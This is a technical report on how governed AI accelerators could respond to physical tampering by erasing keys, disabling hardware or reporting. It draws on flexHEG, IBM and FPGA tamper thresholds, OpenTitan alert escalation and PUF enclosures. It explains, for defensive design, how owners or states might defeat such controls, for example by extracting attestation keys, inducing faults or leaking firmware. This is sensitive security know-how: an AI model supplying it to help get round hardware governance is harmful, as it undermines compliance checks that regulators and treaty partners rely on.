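# Tamper responses for governed AI chips: erasing keys, disabling the hardware or reporting

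## What governed chips protect, and the three ways to respond to tampering

A governed chip is an artificial intelligence (AI) accelerator with a mechanism for proving or limiting how its owner uses it. Accelerators are the class of chip that includes data-center graphics processors (GPUs). Developers train leading AI models on tens of thousands of them at a time, sometimes more than 100,000, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Policy researchers see a chance to govern AI through its hardware, because accelerators are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell and install, and that inspectors can in principle count, whereas anyone can copy software and data in secret.

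*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four uses for governed chips. A chip could report how much computing went into a training run, or show which other chips worked on the same run. It could give its location, so that an exporter can tell whether it has entered a country under export controls. It could also stop running when its licence lapses.

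In all of these uses, the party with the strongest motive to defeat the mechanism is often the chip's owner, who keeps it in a private building and can work on it undisturbed. Designers therefore want sensors that detect attempts to open or alter the device, and a tamper response, which is an action the device takes automatically when a sensor is triggered. The device can erase its secret keys, disable the hardware, or record and report the event.

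### A worked example: flexHEG

One of the most detailed public designs is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) divide it into two parts.

The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules. For example, if a rule caps the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the guarantee processor counts them and signs a certificate if the run stays under the cap. The developer can show the certificate to a regulator or a treaty partner without handing over code, data or the model. In the more robust version of the design, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through the guarantee processor, so no work can bypass it. Changing the rules later requires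 signatures from parties that the participants named in advance.

The secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the accelerator with a physical barrier that shows evidence of intrusion or detects it. Without it, an owner could rewire the board or feed the guarantee processor false readings. The barrier might surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server rack or even an entire data center. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less tailoring to a particular accelerator, but they give an attacker more surface to search for a flaw, and one successful breach exposes every chip inside.

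### Attestation, and why physical access threatens it

The certificate is useful only if a distant reader can trust where it came from. Attestation provides that trust by having the chip issue a statement about its own identity and state, which someone elsewhere checks. The chip holds a secret number, the attestation key, in protected memory, and anyone can get the matching public key. The chip uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message such as "this is device such-and-such, and it started with this firmware". A reader can use the public key to confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that nobody has changed the message since.

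Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab extends the idea to a complete training run. Keys inside the server's main processor and its GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, along with a temporary session key. The session key then signs the code and data that the developer loads afterwards. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures and conclude that this hardware ran this software. The logs do not stop the developer from running something else without logging it.

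An attacker with physical access to the chip can undermine this arrangement in two ways. The first is to read out the attestation key, which lets the attacker sign any statement on any computer and have it pass every check. The second is to leave the key alone and make the chip sign false readings, for instance by resetting a counter of operations, or by installing altered firmware and disturbing the supply voltage just as the chip verifies the firmware's signature. These readings carry genuine signatures, so the recipient sees nothing wrong with them either.

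Current products mostly guard against hostile software. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing, the feature that isolates and attests work on its GPUs, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Rob Stubbs wrote that a processor can hardly protect a whole system against physical threats without the anti-tamper measures of a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-protected device that stores and uses cryptographic keys.

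### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open or alter. Tamper evidence is a lasting trace of intrusion that an inspector can find. Tamper response is an action the device takes on its own when a sensor reading points to intrusion.

Tamper evidence is cheaper to add than tamper response, since a seal or a camera probably needs neither a battery in the device nor a way to destroy it. But evidence is only useful once somebody inspects it. Tamper response works without an inspector, but its sensors must keep running when the owner cuts the power, which in practice requires a battery. Some designs combine the two. A physically unclonable function derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in a component, which can be a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh corrupts the key even without power, and the damage also serves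 as evidence.

Most practical experience with tamper response comes from hardware security modules (HSMs). The American standard FIPS 140 grades them, and in the spring of 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4, the highest, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices but could not say how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. The engineering does not carry over directly to accelerators, because a current accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the enclosure.

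In any device, a tamper response is the third of four steps: sensing, decision, response and recovery. For example, an enclosure may have a fine conductor winding through its wall and a circuit that measures the conductor's electrical resistance. A drill that breaks the conductor changes the reading. Harmless causes can change it too, so the device needs a rule for which changes to treat as a tamper event, meaning a possible intrusion, whatever the real cause. The response has to finish before the attacker can block it, which leaves a time closer to milliseconds than to seconds. Afterwards, someone must find out what happened and either return the chip to service or write it off. A failure at any step undermines the rest. Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism gives no protection if the sensor misses the drill, and it will destroy a chip nobody has attacked if the sensor triggers it by mistake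 during delivery.

### What each response takes away

Zeroization is the deliberate, fast erasure of keys and other protected data. A chip that has lost its attestation key may still compute as before, but it can no longer sign statements that others would accept. To restore that ability, someone must inspect the chip and issue new keys, a process called re-enrolment.

Disablement stops a chip from computing. It can be permanent, or it can be a reversible halt that ends when conditions return to normal or an authorized party lifts it.

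Reporting only reveals the tampering. The chip records it and sends a message, but keeps its keys and its power. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, or heartbeat, and that investigators follow up when one fails to arrive. An attacker who disconnects the chip from the network to block an alarm would then stop the heartbeat too, which would prompt an investigation.

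These responses can be combined. When the goal is to keep data confidential, Petrie and Aarne want the device to delete its data and keys, and they also want the tampering reported, because otherwise the owner might unknowingly put a compromised accelerator back into use.

### Covert and overt adversaries

Discovery harms some intruders more than others. A covert adversary needs the tampering to stay secret. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. The scheme worked only while regulators didn't know about it. An AI developer under domestic regulation would be in much the same position. Fear of whistleblowers would lead it to involve few people, and random inspections would limit it to tampering that is hard to detect, or to a few chips it could plausibly claim to have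 lost. A state that cheats on a treaty while claiming to honor it is also covert, but it might employ hundreds of specialists and may even have helped design the enclosure.

An overt adversary does not mind being discovered. The standard example is a state that openly leaves a treaty and keeps its governed chips. It could assign thousands of experts to find a weakness, then use the same attack on all its chips. The other parties would learn nothing from a tampering report that the state had not already announced. Erasing the keys would do the state little harm if it no longer cares to prove anything. Petrie and Aarne therefore hold that tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, but that a binding promise about future use requires the chip to be permanently disabled before the attacker can get around the guarantee.

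Attackers also differ in how many devices they need to break into. A thief who wants a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may need only one, while a state that wants to escape a licensing scheme might have to modify thousands or millions. An enclosure that can be broken into can therefore still protect the scheme if each break-in takes enough time and equipment.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) concludes more generally that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This is persuasive for states that value their place in a treaty, but tamper evidence is much less useful against a state that has decided to leave.

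### Where things stand in December 2026

Attestation is already on the market. NVIDIA built confidential computing into its H100 GPU and describes it as assurance that the hardware and firmware are trustworthy. VentureBeat compared NVIDIA's newer, integrated approach with AMD's reliance on open standards and advised buyers to check attestation before they deploy. Software makers have begun to build on attestation signatures. OPAQUE, for example, published an open standard that ties model weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

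As far as public sources show, no AI accelerator ships with a full tamper-responsive enclosure. The closest product is a line of Versal chips that AMD introduced in November 2026 (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, to the back of the main one, and the chip will not start if someone tampers with that layer or removes it. This is a disabling response, but the layer guards only against attacks through the back of the silicon. The Versal parts are also adaptive chips, with logic that the buyer can reconfigure, rather than data-center GPUs. They are meant for customers in defense, critical infrastructure, data-center networking and finance.

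Prototypes exist for pieces of a governed accelerator. One flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator to check what it is doing. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented work on using commercially available products to make a GPU destroy itself in response to tampering. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that should keep attackers from extracting data or switching off governance mechanisms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) counts these among the proposed solutions for verifying compliance.

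The more ambitious designs have not been built. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each accelerator, so that defeating any one of them is not enough. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a "secure weight module", essentially a full GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure, used only for inference (running a finished model). They consider it substantially harder to build than an HSM, whose contents are simpler, and likely several years from production. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already calls for accelerators that protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware, though no such product exists yet.

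The estimated delay is longer for more ambitious designs. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers could be ready in one to three years. For guarantees that manufacturers build into the accelerator, they estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until the new chips replace the old ones in frontier development. Ansari cites similar figures for counting operations on the chip, with 18 months to four years of development followed by another four years for wide deployment.

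Because of those timelines, some researchers propose moving the protected boundary off the chip. Cankaya and colleagues would tap every data link between a data center and the outside world and record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic. Their scheme needs physical monitoring of the site but no processor trusted by both sides. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections in a guarded building. Its estimate, based on three weeks of research, is that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored computers.

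## How a device decides that it is being tampered with

The device compares each sensor reading with limits that its designer chose, classifies the result and starts the response for that class. Many designs have at least two classes, with a mild response for readings that often have a harmless cause and an irreversible one for readings that are hard to explain without an attack.

The working examples come from HSMs and programmable chips rather than accelerators. HSM makers publish unusually precise limits because FIPS 140 certification requires a public security policy for each product.

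### Soft and hard tampers in the IBM 4769

The IBM 4769 is a card that plugs into a server and handles tasks such as signing documents and processing payments. It is certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 4. In the card's security policy, IBM (2021) divides tampering into soft and hard events.

A soft tamper is a moderate departure from normal operating conditions. The module keeps its secrets but stays in reset, unable to run, until the condition ends. A hard tamper is an extreme departure or a breach of the enclosure. The module erases its secrets in less than a millisecond and, without them, can never start up again.

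| What the module monitors | Soft tamper: reset, secrets kept | Hard tamper: secrets erased |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0°C (±2°C) | Below −38°C (±3°C) |
| High temperature | Above 83°C (±2°C) | Above 90°C (±2°C) |
| 5 V supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| 3.3 V supply | None | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V (dead) or above 4.2 V |
| Mesh in the enclosure | None | Any break or short circuit |
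| Tamper controller | None | Attempt to change its software configuration |
| Host computer | Reset command | None |

Any one of these conditions is enough. The soft column includes an ordinary reset command, so a soft tamper is weak evidence of an attack.

The gap between the soft and hard limits is much narrower for heat than for cold. It is nominally 7°C at the hot end, but the tolerances could reduce it to 3°C. The reset should help if the module's own work is causing the heat, because a module in reset does less work, but it would not help against a fire or a heat gun.

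The module treats low voltage on the main supply as only a soft tamper, because servers lose power for many ordinary reasons. A dead battery is a hard tamper, because the battery keeps the protection running while the server is off. If draining it had no consequence, an attacker could do that and then take their time opening the card. The module warns that the battery is low before it dies, and IBM advises replacing it as soon as possible.

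The module also detects when it is removed from the host computer. IBM treats removal as a warning and leaves the response to the application. A governed chip that has to stay in a declared data center might need a stronger response to removal.

For the newer 4770, IBM (2023) keeps the same temperature and voltage limits but labels them more clearly. The soft limits of 0°C and 83°C mark the range for cryptographic operation, and the hard limits of −38°C and 90°C mark the range for shipping and storage. According to the 4770 policy, only the hardware can trigger erasure after a tamper event. The card's main firmware is not involved, so an attacker who took over that firmware could not use it to block the erasure.

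### Which limits an accelerator could not copy

Accelerators run too hot for IBM's upper temperature limits. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on a server with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a fully loaded GPU may reach 85°C and slow itself down when the surrounding air is warmer than 28°C. IBM's soft limit of 83°C would put that GPU into reset during legitimate work.

IBM's hard limit of 90°C would be worse, because it could erase the keys of a chip that is still running. An engineer's blog, *GPU Infra Deep Dives*, lists the temperature settings of three NVIDIA models that predate the company's newest chips. All three have a maximum operating temperature of 85°C. The A100 slows down at 86°C and shuts down at 89°C, while the H100 and H200 slow down at 87°C and shut down at 90°C. IBM's limit has a tolerance of 2°C, so it could erase an H100's keys at 88°C, when the chip's own protection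 has only slowed it down. The memory stacked beside the processor runs hotter. On the H100 and H200 it slows down only at about 95°C, so a tamper sensor placed there with IBM's limit would erase the keys before that point.

A designer could put the tamper sensor somewhere cooler, such as beside the guarantee processor, and set its limits from measurements taken there. The designer could instead set the limits relative to each chip model's maximum temperature, as NVIDIA already does for slowdown. NVIDIA's *gpu thermal margin* runbook gives an offset of −2 for the H100, meaning the chip slows down 2°C above its limit, which matches the 85°C and 87°C on the blog. If the hard tamper limit were well above the shutdown temperature, a cooling failure would normally shut the chip down before the tamper response erased its keys. The designer would then have to show that heating the device within that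 wider range does not help an attacker.

An accelerator would need new voltage limits, because the 4769's are set for its 3.3 V and 5 V supplies. The conditions for the mesh, the battery and the controller's configuration do not depend on the processor's heat and could carry over, provided that someone can build a mesh that lets coolant through. Temperature limits differ even among HSM makers. Thales's *Security in Operation* gives a soft limit of 70°C for the Luna USB HSM 7.

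### Rules that the buyer can program

IBM fixes the 4769's tamper-detection rules at the factory, while makers of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer configures, let the buyer write the rules.

Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs have four built-in responses, which Microchip's *Tamper Detection and Tamper Responses* describes:

- **I/O disable** cuts off the chip's general-purpose input and output pins.
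- **Security lockdown** activates all access locks and cancels any earlier unlocking.
- **Reset** powers down the buyer's design and starts the chip afresh.
- **Zeroization** erases stored data and keys.

Sensors and internal checks raise flags, and the buyer's own logic connects flags to responses. That logic may also ignore a flag (Microchip, *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*), which is necessary because many flags have innocent causes. *When is Cybersecurity Not Enough?* (Morin, 2022) lists flags for a damaged mesh, a clock glitch and a wrong passcode, but also for an automatic firmware update and a request for the device's public information. Morin, who works for Microchip, advises engineers to tailor the response to single events or to a series of events over time. For example, the logic could ignore one wrong passcode, lock the chip after five, and erase the keys immediately if the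 mesh breaks.

AMD offers a ready-made tamper monitor called SecMon for its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, which combine processors with programmable logic. According to AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), SecMon monitors the debugging port, can erase a key held in battery-backed memory, and accepts extra alarm inputs from the rest of the system. An equipment maker could connect an enclosure's mesh to one of those inputs, but would have to do the integration itself.

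On AMD's newer Versal chips, the buyer chooses whether tampering triggers an interrupt, a reset, a lockdown, or a lockdown that also disconnects the input and output pins. The buyer can add erasure of the battery-backed key to any of these. According to AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025), the permanent boot code that receives the tamper event can clear only the part of the chip that manages security and start-up. To clear the rest, it has to interrupt a second program, the platform loader and manager, which looks up the chosen response, clears the other parts of the chip and then signals the boot code to clear its own part. This removes more data, but it works only if the second program is still running correctly. IBM avoids this dependence by leaving firmware out of the erasure.

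Some Versal devices contain several pieces of silicon in one package, so an alarm on one piece has to reach the others. AMD's *SSI Devices Secure Lockdown* (2025) specifies separate signal lines for this, so that the alarm does not depend on the network that carries ordinary data. Accelerators built from several pieces of silicon would need something similar.

Letting the buyer program the tamper response is a weakness when the buyer is the suspected attacker. Intel ships its Agilex 7 FPGAs with the anti-tamper response switched off (Intel, 2023), and on the processors covered by STMicroelectronics' *Tamper configuration*, all internal tamper sensors are off by default. These defaults are sensible for a customer protecting its own secrets, but on a governed chip, someone other than the owner would have to set the tamper rules and lock them.

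### OpenTitan's timed escalation

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its alert handler, a circuit that collects alarms from the rest of the chip, makes the response more severe if the problem continues. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* includes a worked example in which the main processor has crashed or an attacker has taken it over:

1. A part of the chip detects a problem and sends an alert. The handler looks up which of four classes, A to D, the chip's software assigned to that alert. Here it is class A.
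2. The handler interrupts the main processor, giving its software a chance to deal with the cause. In the example the processor does not react.
3. A counter adds up the class A alerts. The threshold is 15, so the sixteenth alert starts the escalation.
4. The first phase lasts 1,000 clock cycles, and the handler sends the first of its four escalation signals.
5. The second, third and fourth phases last 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 cycles. Each has its own signal.

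The chip's designer decides what each signal does. A signal might trigger another, more urgent interrupt, reduce the software's privileges, erase secrets or reset the chip. One of OpenTitan's test programs, in the project's *Software APIs*, triggers an urgent interrupt, then switches the chip to its "scrap" state, then resets it.

At an illustrative clock speed of 100 megahertz, the four phases would last 10 microseconds, 100 microseconds, 1 millisecond and 10 milliseconds. The fourth signal would start about 1.1 milliseconds after the escalation began. Healthy software would have some time to intervene, but a person would have far too little.

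An escalation can also begin without a sixteenth alert. The handler can start a timer at the first interrupt and escalate if the software has not dealt with it in time. For serious alerts, a designer can set the threshold to zero so the first one starts the escalation.

Software can normally stop an escalation by clearing the counter. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* explains how to lock this option, after which software can no longer stop the escalation. Whether to lock it depends on how far the designer trusts the processor, because an attacker who controls the processor can cancel every alarm if the counter is unlocked.

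The design also guards against an attacker who cuts the alarm wires. Every few microseconds, at unpredictable intervals, the handler sends a test signal along one of its lines. If no reply comes back, it raises a separate alert. The circuits that carry out the responses also receive test signals, and if these stop for too long, the circuits trigger their responses without a command from the handler. To avoid false alarms, the handler skips parts of the chip that are in reset or have their clocks switched off.

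### Why the response must be fast and need no outside power

An owner attacking a governed chip can cut its power or cool it and, after breaching the wall, try to cut the wires that carry the alarm. The time available to respond runs from the first damage a sensor can detect until the attacker reaches the erasing circuit. AMD's 2024 guide describes immediate zeroization of all unprotected secrets as the expected response at the higher levels of FIPS 140-3, the successor to the standard that IBM used.

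IBM's 4770 can respond quickly because it has little to erase. It keeps a few master keys in a small battery-backed memory that special circuitry can clear in under a millisecond. It stores other long-term secrets in ordinary flash memory, encrypted under those keys, so they become unreadable once the keys are gone.

IBM relies on the battery to keep tamper detection running through power cuts. STMicroelectronics takes the same approach in its STM32U5 microcontrollers, where tamper detection stays active after the main supply goes off, according to its manual chapter *Tamper and backup registers (TAMP)*. Microchip protects the erasure against power cuts. Its *Zeroization* explains that a PolarFire chip writes a marker into permanent memory before it starts erasing. If the power fails, the chip finds the marker at its next start and finishes erasing. This defeats an attacker who cuts the power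 and later restarts the chip, but it is less effective against one who never restarts it and tries to read the remaining data directly from the silicon.

The Thales Luna USB HSM 7, by contrast, detects tampering only while it has power, and its battery only runs a clock. Thales relies on a layer of epoxy over the sensitive parts and states that nobody can extract keys from a module that is switched off. This may be enough to keep keys secret, but a governed chip also has to prevent its owner from altering the hardware. An owner could alter the chip with the power off, then switch it on again at a normal temperature and voltage. The alteration would go unnoticed unless it left a lasting trace for the chip or an inspector to find.

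### Requiring two sensors to agree

A device can reduce false alarms by acting only when two sensors report a problem, but it is then more likely to miss an attack. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading on any given day and misses 5% of attacks, and that the sensors err independently. Compared with relying on one sensor, requiring both to report a problem on the same day cuts the daily chance of a false alarm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but raises the share of attacks missed from 5% to about 10%.

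| Rule for responding | Chance of a false alarm per day | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Either of two sensors | About 1 in 500 | 0.25% |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.75% |
| At least two of three sensors | About 1 in 330,000 | About 0.7% |

Across 100,000 chips, the single sensor would cause about 100 false alarms a day, while the rule requiring both sensors would cause about one every ten days. The two-out-of-three rule looks best overall because it does better than a single sensor on both measures, though it needs two more sensors.

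These figures depend heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent. A failed cooling system heats every temperature sensor in the enclosure, so three of them may raise a false alarm together. Faulty software can also cause false alarms in many devices at once. Microchip had to update its design software because programming files from older versions could raise false tamper flags in PolarFire chips.

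Sensors also do not miss attacks independently, especially when they measure different things. A fine drill can break a mesh without changing the temperature or the supply voltage. If the device responded only when both the mesh and a thermometer detected an attack, it would miss the drill almost every time, and an attacker would need to fool only one of the two sensors. Voting therefore makes more sense among sensors that should all register the same attack, such as several separate conductors running through the same part of the wall. Any single condition on IBM's list for the 4769 triggers the response, without voting.

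A device can also require repeated readings from one sensor. The STM32U5 can wait for two, four or eight consecutive abnormal samples on an external tamper pin before it registers an event. This filters out brief electrical noise but not false readings from a permanently failed sensor, and it can miss an attack that ends before the next sample. OpenTitan's counter has a similar limitation because all sixteen alerts in the example could come from the same faulty source.

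### Waiting for confirmation

Some devices block access to their secrets first and decide later whether to erase them. Each sensor on the STM32U5 can be set to one of two modes. In "confirmed" mode, a tamper event erases the secrets at once. In "potential" mode, the hardware blocks all reading and writing of most of the secrets while software checks whether the alarm is real. The software then either clears the alarm, which restores access, or triggers the erasure.

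Blocking is much safer than carrying on as normal, and it makes a false alarm far less damaging. But the secrets remain in the chip, so an attacker who is already through the wall has more time to reach them with a probe. The check also depends on software that the attacker may have corrupted. STMicroelectronics provides a partial remedy, a watchdog timer that resets the chip if the software stops responding. The designer can set a watchdog reset to trigger the erasure if an alarm is unresolved, so that crashing the software does not prevent the erasure.

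Having a person confirm an alarm takes even longer. When the temperature or voltage of a Luna USB HSM 7 leaves the permitted range, the module halts, and it erases its contents only if the customer has switched on the "Decommission on Tamper" policy. Otherwise, an administrator reads the cause, fixes it, resets the module if necessary and checks that the alarm has cleared. For mild deviations, the module logs a warning that disappears when conditions return to normal.

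This procedure assumes an honest administrator. With a governed chip, the administrator may work for the party under suspicion, so the confirmation would have to come from someone else, such as the manufacturer or a regulator. IBM's 4769 has a related feature, a command that deliberately triggers the tamper response. Each command is unique, and creating one requires IBM's cooperation.

An outside party may need hours or days to investigate, and the owner can cut the connection in the meantime, so the designer must decide what the chip does if no answer comes. If the chip erases its keys after a deadline, a harmless sensor reading followed by a long network failure could destroy them. If it returns to normal operation, an attacker only has to block the message and wait. A chip that stays halted until an answer arrives avoids both problems, but the owner can't use it until then, and its keys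 must stay protected from whatever the owner does to the hardware. Immediate erasure is the safer choice for a broken mesh, because the attacker may be moments away from the keys. The chip can wait for an answer after a moderate rise in temperature if the enclosure is intact and its other sensors still work.

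## Erasing keys: what zeroization removes and what it leaves working

Zeroization works well for secrets that are small enough to erase instantly, when erasing them defeats the attack. Nearly everything worth stealing from an HSM is a secret of this kind. An accelerator is also valuable for its computing power, and erasing keys removes that power only if the chip is designed to need a key to run.

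### How the IBM 4769 erases its keys

The 4769 keeps its most valuable start-up secrets in a dedicated battery-backed memory chip that IBM calls high-speed erase memory. Flash memory would need no battery, but *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker can extract a key from such permanent memory while the device is switched off.

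After a hard tamper, the card actively clears this memory. Cutting its power would be less reliable, because a very cold memory chip can hold its contents for a while without power. The card also clears its other working memory, including the buffers it uses to exchange data with the host computer. The start-up program cannot finish without the erased secrets, so the administrator may notice only that the card fails to initialize.

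The erased secrets include the device key, which is the 4769's attestation key. IBM's root key certifies the card's first device key, and each device key then signs the certificate of the next one. A card that has lost its current key therefore cannot certify a new one. It also has no maintenance mode and does not accept a replacement key entered by hand. The card is permanently inoperative even if its processor is unharmed.

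The card's public keys can survive, since they are not secret. IBM's deliberate tamper command, for example, erases the private device key and the state of the random-number generator but keeps the public keys. Other data on a governed chip should also survive. O'Gara and colleagues propose counters that can only go up, which could record how many operations a chip has performed in its lifetime. If zeroization cleared such a counter, an owner could trigger a sensor on purpose to wipe the record.

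### What FIPS 140-3 requires at its two highest levels

The 4769 was certified under FIPS 140-2, which the United States is replacing with FIPS 140-3. For that reason, *Certificate #4079*, a record kept by the US standards agency NIST, now lists the card as historical. FIPS 140-3 also has four levels, and it takes its detailed rules from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. AMD summarizes the physical requirements in its guide for equipment makers.

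| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the device must detect tampering and respond | Removable covers and doors | The entire enclosure |
| Response | Immediate zeroization of all unprotected secrets | The same |
| Conditions outside the normal operating range | Built-in protection, or rigorous testing instead | Built-in protection |
| Faults that an attacker induces on purpose | No specific requirement | Built-in protection |

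Level 3 also requires a strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings. The word "unprotected" in the second row means a device may leave encrypted data in place if it erases the key.

A higher certification level does not always mean a stronger physical barrier. Immler and colleagues looked at two versions of an HP HSM, one certified at Level 3 and the other at Level 4, both under the older standard. The only apparent difference was that the Level 4 version also erased its secrets when the temperature left a certain range.

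For a governed chip, Level 4 is the better starting point, because an owner working in private can drill through the enclosure's wall as easily as open its door. But the standard relies on an honest operator. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as example attackers, and makes the operator responsible for ensuring that the device's security is sufficient. NIST also warns that conformance alone does not make a device secure.

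### The same step on an accelerator

An accelerator could hold several kinds of key, and erasing each one has a different effect.

| Key erased | What the owner loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | New signed statements that others will accept | Computing |
| Session keys | Current encrypted connections to other chips | Computing, and new connections if the attestation key survives |
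| Storage key | Data stored in encrypted form | Copies elsewhere, and data already decrypted in memory |
| Start-up key | The ability to start from the encrypted firmware | Everything, if the owner can load the firmware another way |

Erasing the attestation key stops an owner from moving it to another device. O'Gara and colleagues explain why this matters for location checks, in which a chip proves roughly where it is by signing its answers to timed challenges from servers in known places. An owner who extracted the key could load it into a second chip, leave that chip in the permitted country to answer the challenges, and run the first chip somewhere else. If the first chip erases its key before the owner can copy it, no device can answer as that chip, and the regulator sees that a chip is missing.

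Losing the key makes the chip much less valuable to a cloud company whose customers demand signed proof. The chip keeps almost all its value for a smuggler who only wants the computing power, and it no longer reports to anyone.

Designers can make an erased chip less useful by preventing it from working with intact chips. In a protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data with a random session key. It then encrypts a copy of that key with the public key of each chip approved to receive the data. A chip that has lost its private key cannot recover the session keys, so it cannot read what intact chips send. This would shut a single chip out of a large training run, but it would be less effective against an owner with thousands of erased chips, who could try to bypass the encryption and connect them to one another.

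**Session keys** also need erasing, because they protect other chips' data. Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients to keep the protocol efficient. An intruder who reads that key from one recipient can read the sender's messages to the others, or forge new ones.

**The storage key.** The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, which is far too much to overwrite in a millisecond. If the device stores them encrypted, it only has to erase a key of perhaps 32 bytes. This protects the weights from a thief who carries off a server or its drives, but not from an owner who has another copy.

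Erasing the storage key also leaves intact any weights that the accelerator has already decrypted and is using. Petrie and Aarne put the speed of an H100's main memory at about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting its 80 gigabytes would take at least 27 milliseconds. That may be too long if the attacker is already through the wall. The alternative is to encrypt the main memory as well and erase its key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce that share. Encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take about 3%.

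### Would erasing a start-up key keep an accelerator off?

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a GPU could respond to tampering by deleting the key it needs to start, and they cite IBM's HSMs as a precedent. For example, the manufacturer could encrypt each chip's firmware with a key unique to that chip, and the chip would decrypt the firmware every time it started. After deleting the key, the chip could no longer decrypt its firmware, so it could not start.

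Petrie and Aarne see a serious weakness in this approach. An attacker who obtains the decrypted firmware once can unlock every device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They raise this objection to keys derived from an enclosure, but it applies to any start-up key, since the decrypted firmware is the same for every chip of a model even though each chip has a different key. Checking the manufacturer's signature would not normally help, because the leaked firmware is genuine and validly signed.

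This also weakens the IBM precedent. An HSM is valuable mainly for the keys inside it, so somebody who managed to restart an erased 4769 would have a card with no keys, whereas a restarted accelerator would be as useful for training a model as it was before.

A designer could make the leak less useful by having the chip's permanent start-up circuitry reject any firmware that it had not decrypted with its own key. The owner would then have to alter that circuitry or bypass its check on every chip, which would be slow if it required laboratory equipment.

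The designer could also encrypt something that differs from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne mention tuned coefficients, settings that a particular accelerator needs to work properly. One chip's settings would not restart another, so a single leak would no longer unlock every chip. However, they note that the tuning procedure could leak too. A manufacturer must be able to tune chips in large numbers, so a state that obtained the procedure could probably do the same.

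Erasing a start-up key would therefore probably stop a smuggler, or a company with no access to the manufacturer's secrets. But it is a poor basis for a treaty that has to hold against a state, which could spend years looking for one copy of the firmware. Physically destroying the chip avoids this weakness, because leaked firmware cannot repair the damage.

### Keys that come from the enclosure

Immler and colleagues note that the battery that powers key erasure adds weight, narrows the device's operating temperature range and rules out long storage. The erasing circuit can also fail. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) add that a circuit running on a small battery has too little power for very sensitive measurements.

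A physically unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure avoids storing the key at all while the device is off. Immler and colleagues built such an enclosure from ordinary flexible circuit board. Sixteen conductors in one layer cross sixteen in another. Wherever two conductors cross, they can hold a small electric charge, and the exact amount (the capacitance) varies slightly from one cover to the next. Comparing neighboring conductors gives 128 values, which the device uses as follows:

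1. At the factory, the device measures the values, derives a key from them and encrypts its sensitive data. It then discards the key but saves some "helper data" for correcting later measurement errors.
2. At each start, the device checks the conductors for breaks and short circuits. It measures the values again and uses the helper data to reconstruct the key.
3. The device decrypts its firmware and other secrets into memory that loses its contents without power.
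4. While the device runs, the same conductors serve as an intrusion alarm. If the alarm goes off, the device erases the decrypted secrets.

A hole drilled while the device is off changes the capacitances, so the device derives the wrong key at its next start and cannot decrypt anything.

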